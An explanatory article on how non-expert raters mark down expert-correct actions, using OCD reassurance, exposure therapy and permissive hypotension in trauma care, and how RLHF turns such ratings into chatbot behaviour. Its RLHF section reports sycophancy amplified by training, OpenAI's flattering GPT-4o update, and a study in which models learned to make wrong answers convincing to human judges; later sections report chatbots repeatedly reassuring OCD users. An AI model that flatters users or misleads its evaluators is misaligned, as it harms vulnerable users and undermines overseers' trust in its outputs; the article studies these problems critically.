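# Expert-correct actions that look wrong to non-expert human raters

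## What does it mean for a correct action to look wrong?

Some actions that experts have good reason to take look careless, cold or harmful to people without their training. An action is expert-correct if people trained in the field would read the best available evidence as supporting it in that situation. Developers train and test AI models partly with the judgments of raters, people who score or compare a model's outputs or actions. A lay rater has no professional training in the field in question, so a cardiologist who grades tax advice is a lay rater for that task. If lay raters mark down an expert-correct action, training can teach the model to avoid it.

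Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) provides a clear example. People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and perform repeated acts (compulsions) to relieve the distress. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that AI models give, uses a message from a person who fears contamination, washes until their hands are raw and spends hours every day thinking about germs. Suppose such a person asks a chatbot, for the sixth time in one evening, whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. The chatbot could reply that HIV does not spread that way, that the person is safe, and that they can ask again whenever the worry returns. Or it could kindly point out that they have now asked six times, that another answer would quiet the worry only briefly, and that they can leave the doubt unanswered and get on with the evening.

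When someone with OCD asks for reassurance, a lay rater would probably choose the reply that gives it, which is warm, accurate and responsive to the question. An OCD specialist would probably choose the reply that declines, because reassurance relieves the anxiety only briefly and tends to make the disorder worse. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, encourages clients to answer the urge for reassurance with "maybe that will happen, maybe not", and warns that chatbots keep reassuring people when a skilled therapist would see that doing so is harmful.

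The evidence for the part of this prediction about lay raters is only indirect. According to *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, sufferers and their loved ones often regard reassurance as a form of support. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 Reddit posts about AI and OCD. Most were negative about AI, and some posters asked how to stop using it for reassurance, but one wrote that reassurance from AI always helped. Neither work showed raters a pair of replies like this one.

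Not every chatbot reassures on demand. One of Barkhuff's posters complained that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations between nine chatbots and users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability. Their automated judge rated the chatbots' behavior least concerning in the conversations with OCD users. The example therefore shows what lay raters would reward, but it doesn't predict what any particular chatbot will do.

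### The four combinations

An action can be right or wrong, and it can look right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with replies to the person who touched the door handle.

| | Looks right to a lay rater | Looks wrong to a lay rater |
|---|---|---|
| **Is right** | Explains what OCD is and how to find a therapist who treats it | Declines to answer the same question a sixth time |
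| **Is wrong** | Promises once more that the person is safe | Advises washing with bleach |

Ratings work as intended in the top left and bottom right cells, where how an action looks matches whether it is correct. The subject here is the top right cell, "right but looks wrong".

Whether a reply is right, and whether it looks right, depends on the situation. The same facts about HIV are right and look right when given once to a person without OCD who wants to know them. A rater who sees only one question and its reply cannot know about the other five questions, and a rater who sees all six still has to know what the repetition means.

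### How ratings become behavior

Developers commonly use ratings to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. First, people pick the better of two replies to the same message, or score a single reply. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on these judgments to predict which of two new replies a rater would prefer, because human judgment is too slow and expensive to use throughout training. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

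None of these stages measures what later happens to the person who receives the reply. The reward model predicts whether raters will approve of the reply. If raters usually pick reassurance over a refusal to reassure, the reward model will tend to score reassurance higher. The chatbot will then drift toward reassurance, even with people and fears that no rater read about, and even if nobody writes a rule that says "always reassure".

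This also links "right but looks wrong" to "wrong but looks right". In a comparison, a vote against the declining reply is a vote for the reassuring one. Single scores have a similar effect, since any probability one reply loses passes to the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a problem similar to the OCD case. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false, and the reply that loses out is the one that corrects the user. The paper proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high reward, and it traces this over-representation to a bias in the raters' choices. Its experiments found that such over-representation was common, with a resulting change in behavior in every configuration examined.

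In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and launched the update, then withdrew it within days. The release included several other changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

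Research on misled raters has concentrated on wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes each to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems with known correct results. RLHF barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task, with a reward model built for that task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. This false positive rate is one of the study's four main measures. None of the four separately measures how often people reject correct answers, which count only toward the overall error rate when rejected.

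This imbalance is understandable. A wrong answer that someone accepts tends to surface later, when the program crashes or a reader checks the passage, but a good action that a model has stopped taking leaves nothing to inspect. Correct actions that look harmful also tend to arise in fields such as medicine, where no answer key exists and a researcher needs experts or outcome data to establish what was right. Finally, a model that fools its overseers is more alarming than one that has given up some good actions, which may only seem agreeable.

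### Who does the rating

The people behind the ratings have changed in the past two years. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, the early ChatGPT was fluent because thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote example replies and scored the chatbot's best ones. Chatbots trained on such scores learned to sound clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars paying professionals to describe in detail what good work in their field contains.

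Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for AI companies, handles much of this work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists doctors, lawyers and social workers among its recruits, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies they work for. Mercor's contractors grade AI work against rubrics, which are detailed lists of written criteria, according to Fortune (2026). In January, Mercor said on its website that it paid experts about $2 million a day. By August, it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). By October, scarce expertise could earn a lawyer $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

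Ordinary users also rate responses when they press thumbs up or down, and hiring specialists doesn't change those ratings. In the OCD example, the user is also the patient, who rates the response just after feeling relief from the reassurance and before they could have felt its harm.

AI models now grade replies too. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used two models to grade nearly 9,000 chatbot replies to people who were venting or asking for advice, and found that the models' grades substantially agreed with those of clinically trained raters. Some developers also have a model rank possible replies against written principles and use the rankings in training.

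Specialist raters can help only where a specialist knows the answer. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Cases where lay people and experts disagree are useful for testing these methods, because a researcher can give a lay rater help and then compare the rater's verdict with the expert's. This comparison is no longer possible once a model knows more than any available expert.

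### Three grounds for calling an action correct

Such a check is only as reliable as the claim that the expert is right. That claim can rest on measured outcomes, professional consensus, or a value judgment that members of a profession share. These grounds often occur together, but they support quite different conclusions about the lay rater.

Measured outcomes are the strongest ground for calling an action correct. The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear and refrain from the compulsion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) cites meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, that found large effects on symptoms. A rater who wants the patient to recover but marks the treatment down as harmful is mistaken about a matter of fact. Trauma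 teams that leave a bleeding patient's blood pressure low are likewise claiming that more such patients will live, which trials can test.

Exposure therapy, in which the therapist refuses to reassure the patient, has measured benefits, but that evidence does not automatically extend to a chatbot that refuses reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI model interferes with what patients learn in exposure therapy. They reason from evidence about relatives, whose reassurance often goes together with worse symptoms and a weaker response to treatment. They add that an environment that never answers is not ideal either. The case for the chatbot's refusal therefore rests, for now, on professional inference from the treatment.

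Professional consensus provides weaker grounds for calling an action correct. It draws on a great deal of experience, and a lay rater who contradicts it is probably wrong, but whole professions have been wrong before. Sometimes there is no consensus. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports how clinicians rated chatbots' handling of simulated users at varying risk of suicide. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split (27.5% of 229 disagreements) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". In those cases, a lay rater could hardly have disagreed with either clinician more than the clinicians disagreed with each other.

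When a rater rejects an expert's value judgment, "mistaken" may be the wrong word. A triage officer who passes over a dying patient relies partly on a prediction about who can survive, which may be true or false, and partly on the view that saving the most lives matters more than helping the worst injured first. A lay rater can accept the prediction and reject the view without any error of fact. The same caution applies to some studies of chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found in two experiments that people rated replies about 9% higher in quality when the replies affirmed the user's side of a personal conflict. In one experiment, the user counted as wrong because a Reddit community had voted that way. This is good evidence that people like affirmation, but the standard of correctness in that experiment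 was a lay moral judgment.

Raters may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who prefers the reassuring reply may have correctly judged which reply is more comforting. The problem is then in the rating instructions, and a better-worded question might remove some of the disagreement without involving experts.

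### Measuring agreement between raters

Claims about consensus need a measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how far raters agree on the same items. The raw percentage of matching verdicts is misleading because raters also agree by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies, each accepts 50, and their verdicts match on 80. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches, so the raters achieved 30 of the 50 further matches possible, which gives a kappa of 0.6. If each rater had accepted 90 replies, chance alone would produce 82 matches, so 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.

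Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters and to incomplete data. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians of how concerning a chatbot's behavior was, and obtained an ICC of 0.31, so less than a third of the variation reflected differences between the exchanges being judged. The clinicians might still agree on a clearer choice, such as the pair of replies about the door handle, but one clinician's score on a fine scale is an unreliable basis for calling a lay rater wrong.

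High reliability does not establish correctness either. If a hundred lay raters all wrongly prefer the reassuring reply, they agree perfectly, and adding a hundred more who share the error would only strengthen it in the reward model. Averaging removes only random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found, in two sets of human ratings, that even individual raters' inconsistency was systematically biased in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

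## Why does exposure therapy look cruel and reassurance look kind?

The specialist who declines to answer the door-handle question a sixth time borrows a rule from exposure therapy. *Support on four paws* (Braun, Michael and colleagues, 2025) defines exposure as confronting patients with whatever causes them strong discomfort, in an objectively safe setting. Therapists use it for phobias, panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and OCD. In the form used for OCD, exposure and response prevention (ERP), patients also refrain from the compulsion that would normally end the distress. To an onlooker, the therapist seems to cause suffering and then withhold relief.

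### How the treatment works

Almost everyone has unwanted thoughts now and then, such as the idea of catching a disease from a dirty floor. *Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most people dismiss such thoughts as mental noise, while people with OCD take them as warnings. They wash, check or avoid the floor, which makes them feel better for a while but prevents them from finding out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

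ERP lets them find out. A course usually takes 12 to 20 sessions, and the therapist uses the first of these to explain OCD and the reasons for the treatment. Patient and therapist then approach the feared situations gradually. Each exercise has the same steps:

1. The patient meets the feared cue, for instance by touching the floor.
2. Distress rises.
3. The patient neither escapes nor performs a ritual such as washing.
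4. The patient sees that the feared result is less likely than expected, and that the distress is bearable and passes.

Researchers still do not fully understand why exposure therapy works. The traditional explanation is habituation, in which distress declines as a person repeatedly encounters the same cue. On this account, a session goes well if the patient calms down.

The newer explanation, inhibitory learning, holds that the old association (floors are dangerous) survives treatment, but the patient forms a second one (floors are generally safe) that competes with it. Therapists who follow this account try to maximize the gap between what the patient predicts and what happens, even if that means going beyond what the patient considers safe. They also repeat the exercise in different places so that the new association holds outside the clinic. Most of the evidence for this approach comes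 from animals and from people without a disorder. For OCD, Abramowitz and colleagues found only one open pilot trial.

Both accounts give the therapist a reason not to soothe the patient when distress peaks. If the therapist did, the soothing would reduce the distress, and the patient would learn only that floors are bearable when somebody is there to help.

### One session, as an onlooker sees it

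The illustrative session below builds on the floor-touching exercise that Abramowitz and colleagues use as their example, but the timings, dialogue and distress scores (from 0 to 10) are hypothetical. The patient fears that dirt from the floor will make her ill.

| Minute | What an onlooker sees | Distress | The therapist's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patient writes down a prediction: she will vomit within the hour, and she will not be able to stand the wait. The therapist reminds her that she can stop at any time. | 3 | She can check a written prediction later. |
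| 5 | The therapist lays a palm on the floor and invites her to do the same. She does. | 6 | She sees the task first and chooses to do it. |
| 10 | She is shaking, and asks whether the floor is clean. The therapist answers, "Maybe, maybe not", and asks for her distress score. | 8 | A firm answer would work like a ritual. |
| 15 | She cries and asks to wash her hands. The therapist says that this is plainly very hard, and encourages her to wait. | 9 | Washing now would end both the distress and the lesson. |
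| 30 | The therapist asks her to imagine falling ill and to describe it aloud. | 6 | She practices having the thought without acting on it. |
| 50 | She has not vomited. She reads out her prediction, and goes home without washing. | 3 | She compares what she feared with what happened. |

Somebody who watches only from minute 10 to minute 20 sees a crying woman whose therapist won't reassure her or let her wash. If the therapist had instead promised at minute 15 that the floor was clean and pointed her to the sink, her distress might have dropped to 2 almost at once, and a recording of those minutes would look like good care. The recording would miss the harm, which would appear later, when she next faced a dirty floor.

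Even a good session can look bad at the end. If inhibitory learning is the right explanation, a patient who still rates her distress at 7 at minute 50 may have gained a great deal, provided she has learned that she was wrong about vomiting and about being unable to cope. An onlooker would see someone leaving therapy more upset than when she arrived.

### How reassurance feeds the doubt

Reassurance for OCD follows a cycle of doubt, question, relief and stronger doubt. In the door-handle example, the answer about HIV is true and relieves the person. But soon they think of something it didn't cover, such as that there might have been blood on the handle or that they forgot to mention the cut on their thumb, and they ask again. USC's *Too Helpful to Help* describes compulsions that expand in this way to take up more and more of a person's life, because "enough is never enough" for someone with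 OCD.

The doubt grows partly because relief rewards asking, which makes the person more likely to ask again. Asking also keeps the subject in mind. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of checking the locks, which sets off thoughts about burglars. The person also credits the answer with keeping them safe. Kemp, Benito and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to exposure*, describe this as a "near miss" feeling, in which nothing bad happened but it seems as if something would have without the precaution.

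The kinder-looking reply can therefore maintain the disorder even if every sentence in it is accurate.

The evidence for this cycle is weaker than the evidence for the treatment. Trials test ERP as a whole and seldom isolate the effect of withholding reassurance. Abramowitz and colleagues report that patients who resist their rituals more consistently are more often well afterwards. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which reassurance seeking falls as OCD improves. Both findings are correlations, and patients who are already recovering may find it easier not to ask.

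Comfort may not always interfere with learning. Braun and colleagues taught healthy women to fear a harmless cue in the laboratory, then exposed them to it alone, with a friendly person, or with a therapy dog. The women with the dog felt less anxious and at first learned less from the exposure than those who were alone, but this difference in learning was gone when the researchers later revived the fear. The team is now testing the dog with 88 people who fear spiders. If the dog helps, the objection to reassurance will look narrower, because the harm would come from answering the feared question and a therapist could freely offer other kinds of comfort.

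### How well ERP works, and for whom

Researchers usually measure the severity of OCD with the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, on which a clinician scores symptoms from 0 to 40. In one recent trial that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, 28 patients averaged 25.3 before ERP, 11.4 afterwards, and 10.9 six months later. Patients who complete the treatment typically see their scores fall by 50% to 70%.

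Those figures include any improvement that would have happened anyway, so comparisons with other groups matter more. The meta-analyses here report these comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A recent meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,793 patients found a g of 0.97 for ERP against placebo conditions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient after ERP was doing better than about 83% of the placebo group. Another meta-analysis, of 48 randomized trials, found an effect of 1.14 at the end of treatment. A meta-analysis of 16 trials found an effect of 0.43 at later follow-up.

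ERP's advantage over active treatments such as stress management was smaller, at 0.37. This comparison is the most relevant to the onlooker's intuition, because stress management looks kind but worked less well. Few people would call medication cruel either, yet patients who received ERP as well as drugs ended 6.6 points lower on the scale than those who received drugs alone, while adding drugs to ERP improved scores by only 0.08 points.

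The case against other gentle treatments is less clear. Inference-based therapy teaches patients to notice when their reasoning moves from what they can see to what they can only imagine, and Abramowitz and colleagues think it may suit people who cannot tolerate ERP. In a trial with 197 patients, scores fell by 10.0 points with ERP and 8.0 with inference-based therapy, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. A rater has much better grounds for preferring inference-based therapy to ERP than for preferring repeated reassurance.

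About 20% of patients do not respond to ERP. In a meta-analysis of 21 trials, 14.7% of adults who began treatment dropped out, and the figure rose to 18.7% when those who refused to start were included. Kemp and colleagues describe serious harm as extremely rare but give no rate. Dropout is a poor substitute for that rate, since people leave therapy for many reasons and some who stay may get worse. ERP can increase anxiety and doubt when done badly, according to Simply Psychology's *Mechanisms of Harmful Treatments for Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, which summarizes a review by OCD specialists.

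This evidence does not cover everyone. Kemp and colleagues are running a trial of therapist training that excludes young patients with a delusional disorder, a pervasive developmental disorder, a conduct disorder or an acute risk of suicide. This does not prove that exposure would harm them, but a rater who objects to exposure for such patients is not contradicting the trials. Therapists must also fit the exercises to the patient's life. For a Muslim patient who washes compulsively, Abramowitz and colleagues advise reducing the excess washing while keeping the ritual washing before prayer.

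In ERP, the patient knows the reason for each exercise, agrees to it, and moves gradually from one to the next, which keeps the treatment from being cruel. A chatbot user who asks about door handles may not have agreed to any treatment or received a diagnosis. The danger may also be real. Someone who has just pricked a finger on a used needle needs facts and a doctor. A chatbot that declines to reassure a user therefore has good reason to explain why.

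### Many therapists share the onlooker's view

Many therapists also distrust exposure, so hiring them as raters may not solve the problem for developers. Kemp and colleagues describe a survey in which 637 practitioners answered questions about their beliefs about exposure, then read four cases in which a therapist used it for social anxiety, panic disorder, PTSD or OCD. They rated, among other things, whether each exercise was ethical, how likely it was to harm the patient, and whether they would be willing to do it themselves. Those with more negative beliefs about exposure reacted more negatively to the cases.

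This is close to a rating experiment in which professionals rate a standard treatment. Their attitudes correlated with their verdicts on particular exercises, but the correlation does not show how many of the 637 disapproved.

Reluctance to use exposure therapy appears to be common. Braun and colleagues cite German data showing that therapists used exposure in fewer than half of behavioral treatments for anxiety disorders and fewer than 30% of those for OCD. They report similarly limited use in the Netherlands and North America but give no percentages. In the surveys that Kemp and colleagues cite, as few as 7% of therapists and patients reported giving or receiving exposure therapy. Lack of training explains part of this, since only 12% to 28% of providers had learned the method. Some therapists also lack the time. Yet even among providers with specialized training, fewer than half had ever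 used exposure with suitable patients.

Therapists who do use exposure often soften it. In a national survey of therapists who treated panic disorder with exposure, about 40% had patients control their breathing during the exercises, and 70% of those did so to make the exercises less unpleasant. Others reassure the patient, apologize for the distress or stop early. Kemp and colleagues argue that these therapists make the same mistake as their patients. A therapist who fears doing harm softens the exercise, sees that no harm follows, and concludes that the softening prevented it.

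Training can change these beliefs. After a one-day workshop, 162 community therapists, most of them new to exposure, held much less negative views of it (effect size 1.50). But therapists often go on avoiding or diluting exposure after such courses, apparently because some of the old beliefs remain. In another study, therapists who tried exposure exercises on themselves lost more of their negative beliefs than those who received standard instruction.

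A rater's experience with exposure therapy therefore matters as well as their profession. A therapist who has never used exposure may judge the scene at minute 15 much as a lay rater would, and a patient who has recovered through ERP may recognize it as good treatment. Developers who recruit "mental health professionals" as raters would benefit from asking about their experience with the specific treatment.

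### What chatbots do

The door-handle example raises the question of whether chatbots already make OCD worse. Nobody has measured this directly. The existing work proposes a mechanism, collects users' accounts, or tests chatbots without patients.

Golden and Aboujaoude argued in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 that repeated exchanges with a chatbot can harm people with OCD or anxiety disorders by reinforcing avoidance, which is common to these conditions, and keeping them from experiences that could correct the fear. The paper does not measure this harm, but its model draws on clinical observation and early research and agrees well with what therapists know about reassurance from relatives.

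Users' accounts make the argument more plausible. In the Reddit posts that Barkhuff collected, some people had started asking a chatbot their questions instead of friends and family, and one suspected that their friends now thought their OCD had improved. Friends get tired of repeated questions, and a therapist can teach them to stop answering, but a chatbot is available all night. Another poster found ChatGPT harder to give up than web searches because it addressed the exact details of each worry. Barkhuff argues that current chatbots harm people with OCD. However, one person chose and coded the 100 posts, so they are evidence that such use exists, but not of how common it is or how it affects symptoms. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* is a clinical report of one person who came to depend on AI for reassurance, but a single case cannot establish whether the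 reliance increased the anxiety or resulted from it.

Two studies draw on interviews with the same 24 adults with self-reported OCD, conducted between May and December 2024. In *Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey* (2026), one participant described searching Google and Reddit for situations like their own to get reassurance. The same person used an app that ranked exposure exercises by difficulty and timed them, so they used technology for both the compulsion and its treatment. In the *Perspectives* study, participants valued reassurance from human clinicians and doubted that AI could replace it. One said that a therapist is "meant to soothe you". The researchers caution that reassurance seeking, a feature of OCD, may have shaped such answers. Neither study measured harm, but the *Perspectives* study suggests that patients, too, may rate a soothing reply highly.

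*Curbside Chatbots* is the largest of the chatbot tests. The researchers wrote 19 cases, including one about OCD, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They asked 41 models five questions about treatment and collected 35,055 replies. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, but in only 66% of replies to clinicians. For OCD, the models suggested two antipsychotic drugs, which doctors sometimes add when a first medication doesn't work well enough, in 83% to 85% of replies to clinicians and 13% to 19% of replies to lay people.

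Models thus adjust their advice to the person who seems to be asking, although part of the difference may arise because the clinician versions always named the disorder, while most of the others described only symptoms. The audit has no answer key, so it cannot show which version of the advice was better, and it does not measure harm. It also covers only one reply, so it would miss a model that first recommends ERP and then repeatedly reassures the same user.

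Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) examine the conflict between comfort and treatment more directly in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They gave four models 250 scenes from exposure therapy for PTSD, in which clients relive a traumatic memory by describing it aloud. In one scene, the client is reliving being in a spinning car, with distress at 8. The reference reply, which follows the treatment protocol, only asks for a new distress score. One model instead told the client that they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. Such replies interrupt the exposure, and three of the four models gave them often. Three models used the words "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

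According to the title, safety training is to blame, but the researchers compared four finished models, not one model with and without that training. A reply's quality also can't be judged by the telltale phrase alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 34% of its replies and still scored highest for therapeutic appropriateness, while the model that almost never used it scored lowest. The scores measure how well replies fit a protocol, and no patients took part, so the study doesn't measure harm either.

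The scores also came from three AI judges, who disagreed much as people do. Their agreement on whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate was low, with a kappa of 0.27. One judge's scores averaged 0.52 out of 1, and another's averaged 0.90. Suhas BN and colleagues say this is because the stricter judge recognized exposure therapy and penalized departures from it, while the more lenient one scored warmth. On whether a reply avoided false reassurance, the judges agreed no better than chance. A developer who used the lenient judge to grade replies during training would reward the model for interrupting the treatment.

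## Why do trauma teams leave blood pressure low?

When a patient is bleeding inside the chest or abdomen, many trauma teams deliberately give little or no fluid and accept low blood pressure until a surgeon has stopped the bleeding. The obvious response is to run fluid into a vein until the pressure is normal, but this may do harm within minutes, whereas the comforting act in exposure therapy does its harm later.

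Bleeding lowers the patient's blood pressure, and the team chooses not to raise it all the way back to normal. Doctors call this permissive hypotension (hypotension means low blood pressure). An onlooker who sees a pale patient and an alarming number on the monitor could easily mistake it for neglect.

### What fluid does to a bleeding patient

Blood pressure pushes blood through the organs. If it falls too far, the organs run short of oxygen and fail. Doctors measure it in millimeters of mercury (mmHg) and usually quote the systolic pressure, the peak at each heartbeat, which is about 120 in a healthy adult. Some studies report the mean pressure over the whole heartbeat, which is lower.

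The same pressure also drives blood out through any hole in a vessel. When the pressure falls, the leak slows and a clot can form over the hole. Raising the pressure again may push the clot off. *Hypotensive Resuscitation among Trauma Patients* (Carrick, Leonard and colleagues, 2016) traces this concern to Walter Cannon, who warned in 1918 that if doctors raised the pressure before a surgeon was ready, "blood that is sorely needed may be lost". *Permissive hypotension/hypotensive resuscitation and restricted/controlled resuscitation in patients with severe trauma* (Kudo, Yoshida and Kushimoto, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers made a small hole in the aorta of pigs and found that bleeding restarted at about the same pressure each time.

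Large volumes of salt solution also make it harder for blood to clot. The solution contains no platelets or clotting factors, so it dilutes those still in the blood. It also cools the patient, and cold blood clots less well. According to Carrick and colleagues, two liters at 25°C can lower the temperature of a 70-kilogram person by up to a third of a degree. About a quarter of trauma patients already have a clotting problem when they reach the hospital.

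Permissive hypotension therefore gives the organs less oxygen but makes the clot more likely to hold. The organs can tolerate this only for a limited time, so teams keep the pressure low only until the bleeding stops. For decades, textbooks instead recommended early, aggressive fluids, partly because of animal experiments in which the researchers controlled the bleeding.

### What current guidelines recommend

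*The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* (sixth edition, March 2023) recommends restricted fluids and a systolic pressure of 80 to 90. If the pressure falls below 80 despite fluids, it recommends adding noradrenaline, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. *Damage Control Resuscitation* (2023), from the US military's Joint Trauma System, sets a higher target for patients receiving blood products. *Blood Pressure Targets in Trauma Resuscitation* (2026), an EMOttawa Blog overview for emergency doctors, compares the European guideline's figures with newer ones from American surgical societies and the European Resuscitation Council.

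| Guideline | Date | Systolic target while bleeding | With a head injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guideline | March 2023 | 80–90 | Mean pressure of at least 80 if the injury is severe |
| Joint Trauma System | June 2023 | 100 | 100–110 |
| American Association for the Surgery of Trauma and American College of Surgeons | 2024 | 70–90 | The low target does not apply |
| Western Trauma Association | 2025 | 90 | At least 100 or 110, depending on age |
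| European Resuscitation Council | 2025 | 80–90 | At least 110 |

Hospitals also set their own targets. UTHealth Houston's undated *Controlled Resuscitation in Trauma Patients Clinical Practice Guideline* sets a target of only a systolic pressure above 70. An expert who follows one of these documents could mark down an expert who follows another, although all set a target below the healthy 120.

### What the trials found

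The first large test, reported in *Immediate versus delayed fluid resuscitation for hypotensive patients with penetrating torso injuries* (Bickell, Wall and colleagues, 1994), took place in Houston and included 598 adults with wounds such as stabbings and gunshots and a systolic pressure of 90 or less. One group received fluid from the ambulance onward. The other had an IV line placed but received no fluid treatment until the operating room. Of the patients who waited, 70% survived to leave the hospital, against 62% of those who got fluid at once (P = 0.04), or about one more survivor for every 13 patients.

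An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews reports that patients who had received fluid arrived at the hospital with a higher average systolic pressure (79 against 72), but their blood took longer to clot (14.1 seconds against 11.4 on a standard test). Anyone who compared the groups by blood pressure on arrival would have chosen the treatment with the lower survival rate.

The trial has weaknesses. The researchers assigned patients by odd and even dates, not at random, and the staff knew which treatment each patient got. Crews that gave no fluid also left the scene two minutes sooner on average, which may account for part of the benefit. Because staff aimed for a pressure above 100 in the early-fluid group, the trial may show that too much fluid is harmful without showing that 80 to 90 is the best target.

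Carrick and colleagues describe a 2002 trial by Dutton and colleagues in which doctors gave 110 bleeding patients fluid or blood to reach a target systolic pressure, which was 70 for one group and above 100 for the other. Four patients in each group of 55 died.

Morrison, Carrick and colleagues (2011) compared target mean pressures of 50 and 65 during surgery. *Hypotensive resuscitation strategy reduces transfusion requirements and severe postoperative coagulopathy* reports on the first 90 patients of their larger trial. *Permissive Hypotension vs. Conventional Resuscitation in Patients With Trauma or Hemorrhagic Shock* (Woodward and Alsabri, 2021) reports that six of these patients in the low group and 12 in the other died within 24 hours. By 30 days the counts were 10 and 13, which was not a significant difference. The low group had less severe injuries to begin with, so the early advantage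 may not have come from the treatment. The full trial was meant to enroll 271 patients but was stopped at 168, partly because it was unlikely to find a difference. Among those 168, 18 patients in the low group and 21 in the other died within 30 days.

*A Controlled Resuscitation Strategy Is Feasible and Safe in Hypotensive Trauma Patients* (Schreiber, Meier and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of giving salt solution to 192 patients treated by 19 ambulance services in the United States and Canada. The bags came in sealed containers of equal weight so that crews couldn't guess a patient's group before opening one. Patients in the standard group were to receive two liters at first, then enough to hold a systolic pressure of 110. Those in the restricted group were to receive a quarter of a liter at a time, and only if their pressure fell below 70 or the pulse at the wrist disappeared. Within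 24 hours, 5% of the restricted group and 15% of the standard group had died, but with so few patients the difference could have been due to chance. The trial tested whether the restricted method was practical and safe, and was not designed to show whether it saved lives.

### How firm the evidence is

Pooling the trials gives a clearer result. *Permissive hypotension versus conventional resuscitation strategies in adult trauma patients* (Tran, Yates and colleagues, 2018) combined five randomized trials with 1,158 patients and found 30% lower odds of death with permissive hypotension (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.92). It rated the trials as poor to moderate in quality. It also probably counted some of Morrison's patients twice, because its patient total equals the combined enrollment of the four trials above and the full version of Morrison's.

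*Permissive hypotensive resuscitation in adult patients with traumatic haemorrhagic shock* (Albreiki and Voegeli, 2017) simply added up the deaths in five trials. With restricted fluids, 123 of 570 patients died (21.5%), compared with 168 of 587 (28.6%) with standard care. Bickell's trial supplied 202 of those 291 deaths, so much of the pooled result depends on one trial from the early 1990s that was not properly randomized.

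A larger meta-analysis found a larger benefit, but it relied on weaker studies. *Risks and benefits of hypotensive resuscitation in patients with traumatic hemorrhagic shock* (Owattanapanich, Chittawatanarat and colleagues, 2018) pooled 24 studies and found that patients given hypotensive resuscitation had half the risk of death (risk ratio 0.50). Small studies with striking results were over-represented, and correcting for this reduced the estimated benefit (risk ratio 0.65). Of the 20 randomized trials, 15 did not describe how they randomized patients.

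A further difficulty is that several trials barely tested the pressures they set out to compare.

| Trial | Target, low against usual | Pressure recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Dutton and colleagues, 2002 | Systolic 70 against more than 100 | 100 against 114 |
| Morrison and colleagues, 2011 | Mean 50 against 65 | 64.4 against 68.5 |
| Schreiber and colleagues, 2015 | Systolic 70 against 110 | 99 against 105 on arrival |
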